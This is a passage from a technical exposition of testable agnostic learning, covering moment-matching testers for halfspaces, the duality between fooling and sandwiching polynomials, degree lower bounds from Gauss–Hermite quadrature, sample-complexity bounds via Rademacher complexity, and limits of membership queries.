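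Gollakota and colleagues remark that the fourth power seems unavoidable in a proof that approximates the indicator of an interval by polynomials. Their proof instead uses characteristic functions to compare the distribution of z on the data with the Gaussian. The characteristic function of z is the average of e^(iτz) as a function of the frequency τ, and its Taylor coefficients are the moments of z, up to fixed factors. When the moments agree up to degree k, the two characteristic functions nearly agree for all frequencies up to about √k, which determines the probability of every halfspace to within Õ(1/√k). Setting this error equal to ε gives k = Õ(1/ε²). Linear programming duality then converts this closeness into a sandwiching pair with small coefficients.

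The three-valued data from the beginning of this section show why this kind of proof cannot use a much lower degree. Those data match the Gaussian moments up to degree 5, but a coordinate exceeds 0.01 with probability 1/6, compared with almost 1/2 for the Gaussian. A larger version of the construction, known from numerical integration, uses n values and matches all moments up to degree 2n − 1. When n is odd, the middle value is 0 and has probability about 1.25/√n. This probability falls to 0.1 at about n = 157, so a moment test has to go beyond degree 313 to exclude the corresponding data. A halfspace that depends on one coordinate is still easy to learn on the three-valued data, since a quadratic can fit any labelling of three values, but the proof fails because the moments up to degree 5 do not determine how many points lie on each side.

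*Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) notes that the bound d^Õ(1/ε²) essentially matches the complexity of learning without a test. The SQ lower bound for plain learning also applies to tester-learners. Kalai and colleagues' first bound for plain learning on the sphere, a close relative of the Gaussian case, also had 1/ε⁴ in the exponent, but for a different reason. They measured a degree-k approximation by its squared error, which is of order 1/√k, and needed this error to be below ε².

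### Why the first tester truncates the data

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester and learner both discard every point that has a coordinate larger in absolute value than some bound B. They do this because the tester has to estimate moments of the distribution behind the sample, and an arbitrary distribution may have infinite moments, or finite ones that can't be estimated well from a sample of reasonable size. Suppose one point in a billion lies at 1,000,000 and the rest are Gaussian. A sample of a million examples misses the outlier 99.9% of the time, yet the outlier adds 10¹⁵ to the fourth moment. Once all coordinates lie between −B and B, a monomial of degree k lies between −B^k and B^k, and Hoeffding's inequality can be used to calculate how many examples are enough for a good estimate.

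Discarding points could hide a problem, so the tester first checks how many would be discarded. For each coordinate, it estimates the probability of exceeding B and rejects if the estimate is ε/(10d) or more. If the data pass, at most about an ε/5 fraction of the points fall outside the bounds. The learner arbitrarily labels these points +1, which adds at most ε/5 to the error. B is large enough that truncating Gaussian data changes the moments by less than the tester's slack.

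Gollakota and colleagues do not truncate. Their tester and learner share a sample, so the soundness proof can treat that sample as the distribution. The sample has finitely many points, so its moments are finite, and the tester computes them exactly. If the sample misses the outlier at 1,000,000, the outlier does no harm, because VC theory concerns how often mistakes occur. A point with probability one in a billion adds at most one in a billion to the error, wherever it lies.

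### What the algorithm costs

There are C(d + k, k) monomials of degree at most k in d variables. The tester has to compute the average of each one, and the learner has to find a coefficient for each one.

| Dimension d | Degree k | Number of monomials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 4 | about 4.6 million |
| 100 | 10 | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 100 | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 100 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ |

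For an excess error of ε = 0.1, the theory requires a degree of order 1/ε² = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions, this is the last row of the table, which has more monomials than any computer will ever be able to handle. Even with only ten measurements per patient, there are 47 trillion monomials.

The error guarantee is weak at the degrees a computer can handle. If ε shrinks like 1/√k, then k = 4 corresponds to an excess error of about 0.5, which a coin flip also achieves, and k = 10 to about 0.32. Even k = 4 takes a lot of memory in 100 dimensions. The regression needs at least as many examples as monomials, so the linear program's table of monomial values has about 2 × 10¹³ entries, or 170 terabytes at eight bytes each.

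In two or three dimensions, the obstacle is the sample size rather than the number of monomials, which for k = 100 is only 5,151 when d = 2 and 176,851 when d = 3. The true average of x¹⁰⁰ for a Gaussian coordinate is about 3 × 10⁷⁸, and it comes almost entirely from points about ten standard deviations from zero. A Gaussian draw lands that far out with probability around 10⁻²³. In a sample of a billion points, the largest value is typically near 6, and the sample average of x¹⁰⁰ is roughly a billion times too small. The tester would therefore reject Gaussian data unless the sample were astronomically large. In the asymptotic bound, this sample requirement appears as the factor k^O(k), which the notation d^Õ(k) hides.

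Because of these requirements, later researchers have often looked for polynomial-time tests with a weaker error bound than opt + ε. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation of the moment test on real data. The regression half would be easy to try at degree 2 or 3 with an ordinary support vector machine package, and the moment comparison takes only a few lines of code. At those degrees, though, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a general halfspace, so the user would learn almost nothing from acceptance about how close the output's error is to opt.

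## Which classes of functions the moment test covers

The soundness proof for halfspaces also works for any class whose functions all have low-degree sandwiching polynomials with small coefficients. These polynomials are hard to construct directly because each must stay on one side of the function at every point. For many classes, Gollakota and colleagues obtain them indirectly, by studying how much a function's average can change on data that pass the moment test.

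### Fooling

A distribution fools a function f up to ε if the average of f under it is within ε of the average under the target distribution. It fools a class if it fools every function in the class. Since f takes the values +1 and −1, its average changes by twice as much as the probability that f = +1. For example, if f is +1 exactly on a halfspace that contains 50% of the Gaussian and 52% of the data, its averages are 0 and 0.04.

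Gollakota and colleagues proved that fooling and sandwiching are equivalent. Fix a degree k and a slack δ, and write ‖p‖ for the sum of the absolute values of a polynomial's coefficients, leaving out the constant term. For any function f, the following two statements are either both true or both false:

- Every distribution whose moments up to degree k are within δ of the target's fools f up to ε.
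- There are polynomials p_l and p_u of degree at most k, with p_l ≤ f ≤ p_u everywhere, such that the target averages of p_u − f and f − p_l are at most ε − δ‖p_u‖ and ε − δ‖p_l‖.

Sandwiching implies fooling by the same argument as in the soundness proof. On data that pass the test, the average of p_u rises by at most δ‖p_u‖, so the average of f rises by at most ε. Similarly, the lower polynomial shows that the average of f falls by at most ε.

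The converse makes the theorem useful. To cover a new class, it is enough to show that every function in the class has nearly the right average on data with nearly the right moments. Researchers had already answered this question in probability theory for many classes. The theorem then supplies the polynomials, with ‖p_u‖ and ‖p_l‖ bounded by ε/δ.

### The linear program behind the theorem

An adversary who wants data that pass the moment test but make the average of f as large as possible chooses how much probability to put on each point. The probabilities must add up to 1, and each moment up to degree k must be within δ of its target value. The average of f and all the moments are linear in these probabilities, so the adversary is solving a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.

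Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here each constraint corresponds to a monomial, so a solution of the dual gives each monomial a coefficient and defines a polynomial p. The dual requires p(x) ≥ f(x) at every point x and minimises the target average of p plus δ‖p‖. This minimum is an upper limit on the average of f that the adversary can achieve. The two optimal values are equal in a finite linear program but can differ when there are infinitely many points. Gollakota and colleagues use a more general duality theory to show that they are equal here. So if no adversary can raise the average of f by more than ε, there is a polynomial p_u above f whose target average plus δ‖p_u‖ is within ε of the target average of f. The same argument for −f gives p_l.

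A one-dimensional example shows the two programs meeting. Let f(x) be +1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, so that its Gaussian average is 0, and require the moments up to degree 5 to match exactly. The adversary can use the three-valued data from the previous section, which take the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. On these data f is +1 with probability 5/6, so its average is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. A solution of the dual is

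p_u(x) = 1 + (√3/2)x − (2/3)x² − (√3/18)x³ + (1/9)x⁴.

This polynomial is on or above f everywhere and touches it at exactly the three points. Its Gaussian average is 1 − 2/3 + 3/9 = 2/3, which matches the adversary's value. The adversary cannot get a higher value, because any data with the right moments give p_u an average of 2/3, and f is never above p_u. No polynomial of degree at most 5 above f can have a lower Gaussian average, because its Gaussian average equals its average on the three points, which is at least 2/3.

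### Why the degree must grow

The n-valued version of the previous section's data, known as Gauss–Hermite quadrature, limits what a moment test of a given degree can achieve. Here n is odd, and the points are the zeros of the Hermite polynomial H of degree n. For n = 3, H is x³ − 3x, with zeros at −√3, 0 and √3. We choose the n probabilities by solving n linear equations, so that all moments up to degree n − 1 match the Gaussian's. The moments up to degree 2n − 1 then match as well. To see why, we divide a polynomial p of degree at most 2n − 1 by H, which gives p = qH + r, where q and r have degree at most n − 1. Under the Gaussian, H is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, so qH has average 0. It also has average 0 over the chosen points, because H is 0 at each of them. In both cases the average of p therefore equals the average of r, and the two averages of r are equal because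 r has degree at most n − 1.

The data's moments stop matching the Gaussian's at degree 2n, because the square of H is 0 at every chosen point but averages n! under the Gaussian. For n = 3, the sixth moment of the three-valued data is 9, compared with 15 for the Gaussian.

The probability of the middle point, 0, is the product (2/3)(4/5)(6/7)…((n − 1)/n), which is close to √(π/(2n)). It is 0.53 for n = 5 and 0.32 for n = 15. This probability is also the average of the halfspace f above, by symmetry, while the Gaussian average of f is 0. The data therefore fool f up to ε only if √(π/(2n)) is at most about ε, so n must be at least about π/(2ε²). A moment test that guarantees fooling therefore needs a degree of about π/ε² or more, which is over 31,000 for ε = 0.01. The same bound holds in d dimensions, because an adversary can use the n points for one coordinate and leave the others Gaussian.

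Since a degree of Õ(1/ε²) is enough for halfspaces, the dependence on ε is optimal up to logarithmic factors for any proof that relies on fooling.

### Classes on the cube

The duality comes from research on pseudorandomness, where the goal is to replace a long string of random bits with one computed from a much shorter random seed. The replacement should leave the average of every function in some class almost unchanged. A randomised algorithm can then become a deterministic one that tries all the seeds.

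If each bit is +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so the only moments that matter are averages of products of different bits. For uniform bits, these averages are all 0. If they are 0 for all products of up to k bits, then any k of the bits are uniform and independent, and the distribution is called k-wise independent. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent uniform bits and x₃ = x₁x₂, then any two of the three bits are independent. But the majority of the three is +1 only when all of them are +1, so it is +1 with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2 for three independent uniform bits. Majority is a halfspace, so pairwise independence does not fool halfspaces.

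In 2009 Louay Bazzi proved that fooling and sandwiching are equivalent for bits, and Gollakota and colleagues extended the result to continuous distributions. For the cube, existing results were almost enough. If all moments of a sample up to degree k are within δ of 0, the sample is within total variation distance δ·d^k of an exactly k-wise independent distribution. A tester with slack ε/(4d^k) can therefore rely on any theorem about exact k-wise independence. So if k-wise independence fools a class up to ε/4, the class has a tester-learner that runs in time d^O(k)/ε².

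For halfspaces on the cube, k = Õ(1/ε²) is enough. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan independently extended their direct method to the cube, but with a degree of Õ(1/ε⁴), as in the Gaussian case. The results on k-wise independence also cover two richer classes:

- A polynomial threshold function (PTF) of degree q labels a point by the sign of a polynomial of degree q. A halfspace is a PTF of degree 1, and a rule that separates the inside of an ellipsoid from the outside has degree 2. For degree 2 on the cube, k = Õ(1/ε⁹) is enough.
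- A constant-depth circuit has a fixed number t of layers of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs. With s gates, k = (log s)^O(t) · log(1/ε) is enough. The proof that sandwiching polynomials exist for these circuits goes through duality and does not construct them.

For decision trees, the polynomials are easy to write down. A decision tree branches on one bit at a time and ends in one of s leaves, each with a label. Cutting off everything below depth D gives the sandwich, with +1 at every cut for the upper function and −1 for the lower one. There are at most s cuts, and a uniformly random input reaches each one with probability 2^(−D), so the average gap between the two functions is at most 2s/2^D. This is at most ε once D is at least log₂(2s/ε). For s = 100 and ε = 0.1, D = 11 is enough.

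Both sandwiching functions are polynomials of degree at most D. For each leaf, the function that equals 1 when the bits lead to that leaf and 0 otherwise is a product of at most D factors of the form (1 + x_i)/2 or (1 − x_i)/2. The absolute values of the product's coefficients add up to 1, so the sum for each sandwiching polynomial is at most s, whatever the dimension. This is much smaller than the sum for halfspaces, which can grow like a power of d. According to the overview in Bun and colleagues' paper, the running time for decision trees is d^O(log(s/ε)).

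### Classes under the Gaussian

For continuous data, Gollakota and colleagues cover any function of a constant number of halfspaces. The value of such a function at a point depends only on which of the halfspaces contain the point. Examples are the intersection of three halfspaces and the function that is true when exactly one of two halfspaces contains the point. The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), the same form as for a single halfspace.

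The moment test also works for some non-Gaussian target distributions. The proof requires two properties of the projection z of the data onto any direction: no short interval contains much of the probability, and the chance that |z| exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−Ct^(1+α)) for some constants C and α > 0. The degree is Õ(1/ε^((1+α)/α)), so the exponent is 2 for the Gaussian, which has α = 1, and 3 for distributions with slightly heavier tails, α = 1/2. The uniform distribution on a sphere and all strongly log-concave distributions, whose densities fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, also have α = 1.

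As α approaches 0, the exponent grows without bound, and the method fails for the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|). The proof compares characteristic functions through their Taylor series. At frequency τ, the error after k terms is about τ^k times the k-th moment, divided by k!. For even k, the k-th moment of the Laplace distribution is k!, so the error is about τ^k. This is small only for τ below 1, but the proof requires frequencies of order 1/ε.

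Earlier theorems on fooling polynomial threshold functions (PTFs) under the Gaussian assume that any k coordinates are jointly Gaussian, which a moment test cannot guarantee. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* proves that, for any constant degree q, approximately matching the Gaussian's moments up to an order polynomial in 1/ε is enough to fool all degree-q PTFs. The running time is therefore d^poly(1/ε). Before this, no efficient tester-learner was known even for degree 2 under the Gaussian.

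The same paper shows that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's direct method does not extend to PTFs. For a halfspace, their method takes a one-variable polynomial that approximates the sign function and substitutes w·x − t for the variable. The natural extension would substitute the polynomial that defines the PTF, but this fails for sign(x³). Under the Gaussian, x³ takes very large values too often for polynomials in x³ to approximate this function arbitrarily well, even though it equals sign(x), which polynomials in x can approximate that well.

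Testable learning of PTFs may take longer than learning them without a test. Learning without a test takes time d^O(q²/ε⁴), and the best SQ lower bound for both problems is d^Ω(q²/ε²). The upper bound for testable learning depends far more steeply on q and ε, and nobody knows whether this is necessary.

### Functions that vary in only a few directions

In the result for functions of k halfspaces, the degree grows exponentially with k, so the result is useful only when k is a small constant. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced the growth to k⁵. Its method applies to any function that depends only on the projection of its input onto some k-dimensional subspace, provided that the probability of a point landing within distance ρ of the function's boundary is at most σρ for some number σ. For one halfspace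 under the Gaussian, the points within ρ of the boundary form a strip of width 2ρ, whose probability is at most 0.8ρ.

The upper polynomial comes from three steps:

1. Expand the +1 region by a distance ρ, and let the function fall gradually from +1 to −1 across the added margin. The result lies on or above f, differs from it only near the boundary, and has slope at most L = 2/ρ. Choosing ρ of order ε/σ keeps the average difference below ε.
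2. Approximate this function to within ε on a ball of radius R. A classical theorem of approximation theory gives a polynomial p₁ of degree about LRk/ε that does this.
3. Outside the ball p₁ may fall below f, so add ε plus the term ε(2|x|/R)^(2j), where |x| is the distance from the origin. The term is at most ε inside radius R/2. For large enough j, it outweighs p₁ everywhere outside radius R.

The radius R has to be large enough that the polynomial's rapid growth outside the ball adds little to its average. The polynomial can reach about e^(LRk/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while the Gaussian probability of leaving the ball is about e^(−R²/k). Balancing the two gives R of order Lk²/ε, so the degree is of order L²k³/ε². Since L is of order σ/ε, the final degree is Õ(σ²k³/ε⁴).

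The last step is to bound σ for each class. An arbitrary function of k halfspaces can change only where one of the halfspaces changes, so its σ is at most the sum of theirs, which is O(k). For an intersection of k halfspaces under the Gaussian, σ is only O(√log k). For convex sets that vary in k directions, σ is O(k log k), and for degree-q PTFs that vary in k directions, it is O(q³k). At ε = 0.1, the previous bound on the degree was O(k⁶) for intersections. For PTFs, it was at least doubly exponential in q but did not depend on k.

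For a single halfspace the new degree is Õ(1/ε⁴), worse than the Õ(1/ε²) of Gollakota and colleagues, so the older bound remains the better choice when k is small and ε is tiny. These are the best running times among the results above:

| Class | Target distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Gaussian, other strongly log-concave | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Halfspaces | Uniform on the cube | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
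| Decision trees with s leaves | Uniform on the cube | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Circuits of depth t with s gates | Uniform on the cube | d^((log s)^O(t) · log(1/ε)) |
| PTFs of degree 2 | Uniform on the cube | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
| PTFs of any constant degree | Gaussian | d^poly(1/ε) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | d^Õ(k³/ε⁴) |
| Functions of k halfspaces | Gaussian | d^Õ(k⁵/ε⁴) |
| Convex sets varying in k directions | Gaussian | d^Õ(k⁵/ε⁴) |
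| PTFs of degree q varying in k directions | Gaussian | d^Õ(q⁶k⁵/ε⁴) |

All the cube results match the best running times known for plain agnostic learning when Gollakota and colleagues wrote. For intersections of k halfspaces, the bound is worse than the one for plain learning, whose exponent grows only logarithmically with k, as Klivans and colleagues point out. The bound for convex sets is useful only when k is much smaller than d, and no efficient tester-learner exists for convex sets that vary in all d directions.

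### Every tester-learner gives a test of fooling distance

The mixture test of Bun and colleagues connects fooling to testable learning in general, beyond the one test analysed so far. It labels the user's points +1 and fresh draws from the target −1, and it turns any tester-learner for a class into a test of fooling distance. For halfspaces on a line, this distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, which statisticians use in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the class contains every function, it is total variation distance.

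Let P be the unknown distribution and Q the target, each supplying half of the mixture. A function f makes a mistake when it gives −1 to a point from P or +1 to a point from Q, so its error is

½·P(f = −1) + ½·Q(f = +1) = ½ − ½·[P(f = +1) − Q(f = +1)].

The function with the lowest error is the one for which the difference in brackets is largest. If the class contains −f whenever it contains f, as halfspaces do (apart from points exactly on the hyperplane), this largest difference is the fooling distance. Hence

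opt = ½ − ½·dist(P, Q).

In the three-valued example, the halfspace x ≥ 0 contains 5/6 of the data and 1/2 of the Gaussian. No other halfspace has a larger gap, so the fooling distance and opt are both 1/3. Counting errors directly gives the same value for opt, since the halfspace misclassifies 1/6 of the points labelled +1 and 1/2 of those labelled −1, which average to 1/3.

To detect a fooling distance above ε, the test runs the tester-learner with excess error ε/5 and rejects if the tester-learner rejects. Otherwise it estimates the error of the output hypothesis on O(1/ε²) fresh draws from the mixture, which is accurate to within ε/8, and rejects if the estimate is below 1/2 − 7ε/40. Take ε = 0.1, so that the threshold is 0.4825:

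- If P = Q, the mixture has the target marginal, so the tester-learner must accept, and its hypothesis has error exactly 0.5. The estimate is at least 0.4875, and the test accepts.
- If the fooling distance is above 0.1, opt is below 0.45. Any hypothesis that the tester-learner outputs has error below 0.47, and the estimate is below 0.4825. The test rejects.

Both statements hold with high probability. The extra computation is small, so every row of the table also gives a test of fooling distance with about the same running time, at slightly different values of ε. For halfspaces, O(d/ε²) examples are enough, so the obstacle is computing time, as it is in learning.

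In a medical example from Bun and colleagues, the recorded features of the general population are uniform random bits, and a researcher has the features of patients with some disease. If the patients' features are also uniform, they carry no information about the disease. If a small decision tree describes a group that is over-represented among the patients, the fooling distance for decision trees is large, and the test detects this deviation from uniform in time d^O(log(s/ε)).

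The reduction can also give a test for total variation distance if the unknown distribution has a simple form. Suppose the probability of each string on the cube is a degree-2 polynomial in its bits. Then some degree-2 polynomial is positive on exactly the strings that are more likely than under the uniform distribution, so a single degree-2 PTF picks them out. The total variation distance is the difference between this set's probabilities under the two distributions, so it equals the fooling distance for degree-2 PTFs. Testing uniformity within this family takes time d^Õ(1/ε⁹), whereas testing it for arbitrary distributions needs about 2^(d/2) samples.

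The reduction also implies that if testing fooling distance for a class is hard, then so is testable learning of that class. But learning can be harder than testing. For rules that label points +1 on a union of k intervals of a line, O(√k) samples are enough to test fooling distance at a fixed ε, while learning needs on the order of k.

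## When checking costs more than learning

Testing the Gaussian assumption adds little to the resources needed to learn halfspaces. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found two other classes for which any test of the distributional assumption adds far more.

An agnostic learner that trusts the Gaussian assumption can learn convex sets in time d^Õ(√d/ε⁴), and the known lower bound is d^Ω(√d). Monotone functions on the d-bit cube can be learned under the uniform distribution in time 2^Õ(√d/ε²). A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes its label from +1 to −1. For both classes, every tester-learner needs 2^Ω(d) samples, and therefore at least that much time.

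The lower bounds show that a moment test, which works for halfspaces, cannot work for these two classes, even though the learners for all three use polynomial regression. They also show that no general method can turn every learner into a tester-learner that is nearly as efficient.

### A list of points that can take any labels

The proof reuses the long list of Gaussian points that no small sample can distinguish from the Gaussian itself. This time, a fair coin flip decides each point's label. In 100 dimensions, some convex set will almost certainly match all the labels, even if the list has a million points.

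To see why, take two points z and z′ from the list and draw the hyperplane through z perpendicular to the direction of z. The point z′ lies on or beyond this hyperplane only if z·z′/|z| ≥ |z|. For a fixed z, the left side is a standard Gaussian draw, while |z| is typically about √d = 10 for d = 100. Averaged over z, the probability that z′ lies on or beyond the hyperplane is at most ½ · 2^(−d/2), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A million points form about 10¹² ordered pairs, so with probability above 99.9% this happens for no pair. Every point on the list then has a hyperplane through it with all the other points strictly on the origin's side.

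The convex hull of the points labelled +1 is the smallest convex set that contains them. A point labelled −1 cannot be in the hull, because its hyperplane separates it from all the +1 points. The hull therefore matches every label. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. By this calculation, convex sets shatter up to roughly 2^(d/4) Gaussian points.

Monotone functions shatter long lists for a similar reason. For two random strings of 100 bits, the probability that the first is at most the second in every position is (3/4)^100, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In a list of 100,000 random strings, the chance that some pair is ordered this way is below 0.4%. If no pair is ordered, then however the strings are labeled, the function that outputs +1 exactly on strings at or above some listed +1 string is monotone and matches every label.

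### Why a small sample cannot reveal the pattern

One source of data draws points from the true Gaussian and labels them by coin flips, so every function has error 1/2 and opt is 1/2. A second source draws from the list of a million points with their fixed labels, and opt is 0 because a convex set fits them all. A sample of 100 points from the list repeats a point with probability at most 0.5%. A sample with no repeats looks exactly like a sample from the first source.

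By completeness, the tester must accept the first source, since its marginal is Gaussian and the labels may be arbitrary. It must therefore accept the second source almost as often, so by soundness the learner must reach error ε there. But the learner has seen at most 100 of the million labels, and the others are independent coin flips. Its error is therefore close to 1/2, which violates soundness, so no tester-learner can work with so few samples.

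The same argument works until the sample size reaches about √M, where M is the length of the list, because repetitions then become likely. This gives a lower bound of about 2^(d/8) samples for convex sets and 2^(d/10) for monotone functions. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's own proof has smaller constants in the exponent but a stronger conclusion. With at most 2^(0.01d) samples, the learner's expected advantage over random guessing on convex sets is only 2^(−Ω(d)), even though some convex set predicts the labels perfectly.

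Letting the tester look at the labels does not help, because they are coin flips in both cases. (Pure noise and a perfect fit are also confused in tests for label noise of rate 1/2.) A weaker benchmark, such as error 100·opt + ε, does not help either, because opt is 0 on the list and the learner would still have to find an almost perfect rule. Gollakota and colleagues state the lower bound for any guarantee of the form ψ(opt) + 0.49, where ψ is increasing and ψ(0) = 0.

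These bounds describe growth in d and are small in moderate dimensions. For d = 100, 2^(d/8) is only about 5,800 samples. Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, it exceeds d^√d, the requirement for plain learning, only when d reaches about 12,000.

### Why matching moments is not enough

The convex hull in this argument contains about half of the points on the list but almost none of the Gaussian's probability mass. By the same calculation as before, a fresh Gaussian point lands in the hull of the million points with probability below one in a billion. So the constant function −1 approximates the hull almost perfectly under the Gaussian but is wrong on about half of the list.

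Low-degree polynomials approximate convex sets well on average under the Gaussian, but convex sets have no sandwiching polynomials of low enough degree for a moment test.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that agnostic learning of monotone functions is sensitive to the assumption of uniform data. For fixed ε, it takes time 2^Õ(√d) on exactly uniform data, but 2^Ω(d) when the data are only guaranteed to be extremely close to a distribution in which any d^0.99 of the bits are uniform and independent. This follows because testing for that closeness takes only 2^Õ(d^0.99) time, so combining the test with a faster learner would give a tester-learner that beats the lower bound.

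### How many samples testable learning needs

Gollakota and colleagues extended the argument from shattering, where a class can fit any labels perfectly, to classes that fit random labels only somewhat better than chance. They obtained bounds for every class and target distribution.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. We draw m points from the target distribution, give each a random label σ of +1 or −1, and compute the average of σ·f(x) over the points for each function f in the class. This average is the correlation between f and the labels, and a correlation of c corresponds to an error of (1 − c)/2. The Rademacher complexity R_m is the expected value of the largest absolute correlation that any f achieves. It is 1 if the class always shatters the sample. For halfspaces in d dimensions under the Gaussian, R_m is of order √(d/m), so their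 ability to fit random labels vanishes as the sample grows.

The two bounds are:

- If R_m ≤ ε/5, then m + O(1/ε²) samples are enough for testable learning with excess error ε.
- If R_M ≥ 5ε, then testable learning needs Ω(√M) samples, provided that M is at least of order 1/ε² and that M draws from the target rarely contain a repetition.

The upper bound comes from a simple tester-learner. The tester computes the Rademacher complexity of the sample and accepts if it is at most ε/4. The learner then outputs the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. When the tester accepts, every function's sample error is within ε/4 of its true error, up to a term of order 1/√m. The proof applies this bound to both the output function and the best function in the class, which contributes ε/2, and a large enough sample keeps the remaining terms below ε/2. The output's true error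 is therefore at most opt + ε.

This tester never compares the data with the target distribution. The target matters only for completeness, where the condition R_m ≤ ε/5 ensures that a sample from it passes. For halfspaces, the method needs only about d/ε² samples, far fewer than the d^Õ(1/ε²) the moment test needs. But the tester has to find the halfspace that best fits random labels, and the learner the one that best fits the real labels. No one knows how to do either efficiently, so the theorem determines how much data is needed but not how much computing time.

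For the lower bound, an adversary randomly labels a list of M points. Some function in the class then has error at most 1/2 − 2ε on the list. Soundness requires the learner to reach error 1/2 − ε, which it cannot do after seeing only a tiny fraction of the labels.

Up to constants, the upper bound is the square of the lower bound. For halfspaces with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 10,000 and √d/ε is 100. Bun and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that this quadratic gap remains for testable learning. They prove similar bounds for testing fooling distance, where the gap cannot be closed because some classes nearly match the upper bound and others the lower. In their model of testable verification, a verifier with help from an untrusted prover still needs Ω(√M) samples when R_M exceeds 4ε and M is at least of order 1/ε⁴.

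### Uniform convergence

Rademacher complexity determines, up to constant factors, whether a class has uniform convergence, meaning that the sample errors of all its functions are close to their true errors at the same time. Uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for learning when the learner must work on every distribution. When the distribution is fixed in advance, it is sufficient but not necessary. For example, convex sets can be learned under the Gaussian even though they lack uniform convergence. If the labels are coin flips, some convex set fits the sample perfectly but has a true error of 1/2.

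A learner for a known distribution can avoid this problem by considering only finitely many representatives, chosen so that every function in the class differs from one of them with probability at most ε. The number of samples it needs depends on the metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of representatives. But the representatives are only good for that distribution. For example, the constant −1 approximates the hull very well under the Gaussian but is useless on the list.

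A tester-learner has to rule out such lists, so it needs uniform convergence again, up to the quadratic gap. Gollakota and colleagues argue that testable learning is the more realistic model of learning under a distributional assumption, and that the classical theory holds in this model. This is a fair point when nobody can guarantee that the marginal satisfies the assumption. If the user generates the points and only the labels are unknown, no test is needed and the learner that uses fewer samples is safe.

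They also relate the result to large neural networks, which often generalise well even though they can fit random labels on their whole training set. The theorem largely leaves open how many samples a tester-learner needs for such classes. If a class shatters a typical sample of M = 1,000,000 points, the Rademacher tester would reject that sample, but the proof of the lower bound only rules out tester-learners that use up to √M/100 = 10 samples.

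### Whether choosing the points helps

So far, the learner has only used the examples it was given. In the membership query model, it can also choose any point and get its label. This requires a fixed labelling function that can be evaluated anywhere. A company studying an existing piece of software may have such a function, but a hospital does not have one for invented patients.

When the distribution is known, queries can save a lot of time. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of the d bits. Under the uniform distribution, learning k-juntas with queries takes time 2^O(k) times a polynomial in d, while the SQ lower bound for learning from random examples is d^Ω(k). For d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants, 2^k is about a thousand and d^k is 10³⁰. But in agnostic learning without any distributional assumption, queries give essentially no advantage.

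Lange and Qiao (2025) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that if a tester-learner with queries takes time t, then some agnostic learner that uses only random examples takes time polynomial in t on the same target distribution. This rules out speed-ups like the one for juntas, but it leaves open whether queries make testing itself faster, because the query-free learner does not have to test anything.

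Their proof uses refutation, the task of deciding whether the labels in a data set are pure noise or whether some function in the class fits them better than chance. An earlier theorem turns any efficient refuter into an efficient agnostic learner, so the proof only needs to build a refuter from a tester-learner with queries. The difficulty is that the refuter has only random examples and cannot answer queries truthfully.

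In the simplest case, the points are uniform on the cube, every function in the class gives each label to half of the strings, and the labels are either coin flips or exactly those of some function g in the class. The refuter works as follows:

1. Invent a random function f by flipping a coin for each point the first time its value is needed.
2. Keep only the examples whose real label agrees with f, which is about half of them.
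3. Run the tester-learner on part of the kept examples, and answer each of its queries with the value of f.
4. If it rejects, answer "structure". If it outputs a hypothesis, measure the error on the remaining kept examples, and answer "structure" if it is at most 1/10 and "noise" otherwise.

If the real labels are coin flips, step 2 keeps each example with probability 1/2 regardless of its point, so the kept points are still uniform. By completeness, the tester-learner usually outputs a hypothesis. The values of f at new points are fresh coin flips, so the hypothesis has error about 1/2 and the refuter answers "noise".

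If the real labels come from g, then f and g agree on every kept example. On the distribution of kept points, g is a perfect hypothesis, so opt is 0. By soundness, the tester-learner must reject or output a hypothesis with error at most ε, and either way the refuter answers "structure". The queries don't help in either case, because the refuter made up all the answers.

The full proof also handles unbalanced labels and functions that fit only approximately. It requires that samples rarely repeat and that queries rarely hit a test point. On the cube, this holds as long as the number of samples plus 1/ε² times the number of queries is far below 2^(d/2).

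The result for juntas assumes that learning parities on k bits from noisy random examples takes time d^Ω(k). A parity labels a string by whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Under this assumption, testable learning of k-juntas also takes time d^Ω(k), even with queries. Without queries, testing adds almost nothing to the running time, because learning is already slow. With queries, learning is much faster without a test than with one.

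Weakening the benchmark to c·opt + ε does not help with juntas for any constant c. The general reduction becomes useless at c = 2, so Lange and Qiao give a separate argument for this class. They replace the first ℓ bits of every example with random bits, keep the labels, and run the refuter for each ℓ from 0 to d. At ℓ = 0 a junta fits the labels, and at ℓ = d the labels are independent of the examples, so the refuter's answer must change at some ℓ. It can change only when the newly randomized bit is one the function depends on. Repeating this finds the relevant bits one at a time, using only random examples.

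Lange and Qiao also show, without any unproved assumption, that the SQ lower bounds apply to every tester-learner that uses queries only to estimate averages, such as how often flipping a particular bit changes the label. Several fast query learners, including those for decision trees, use queries only in this way, so adding a test to them would require using queries differently.

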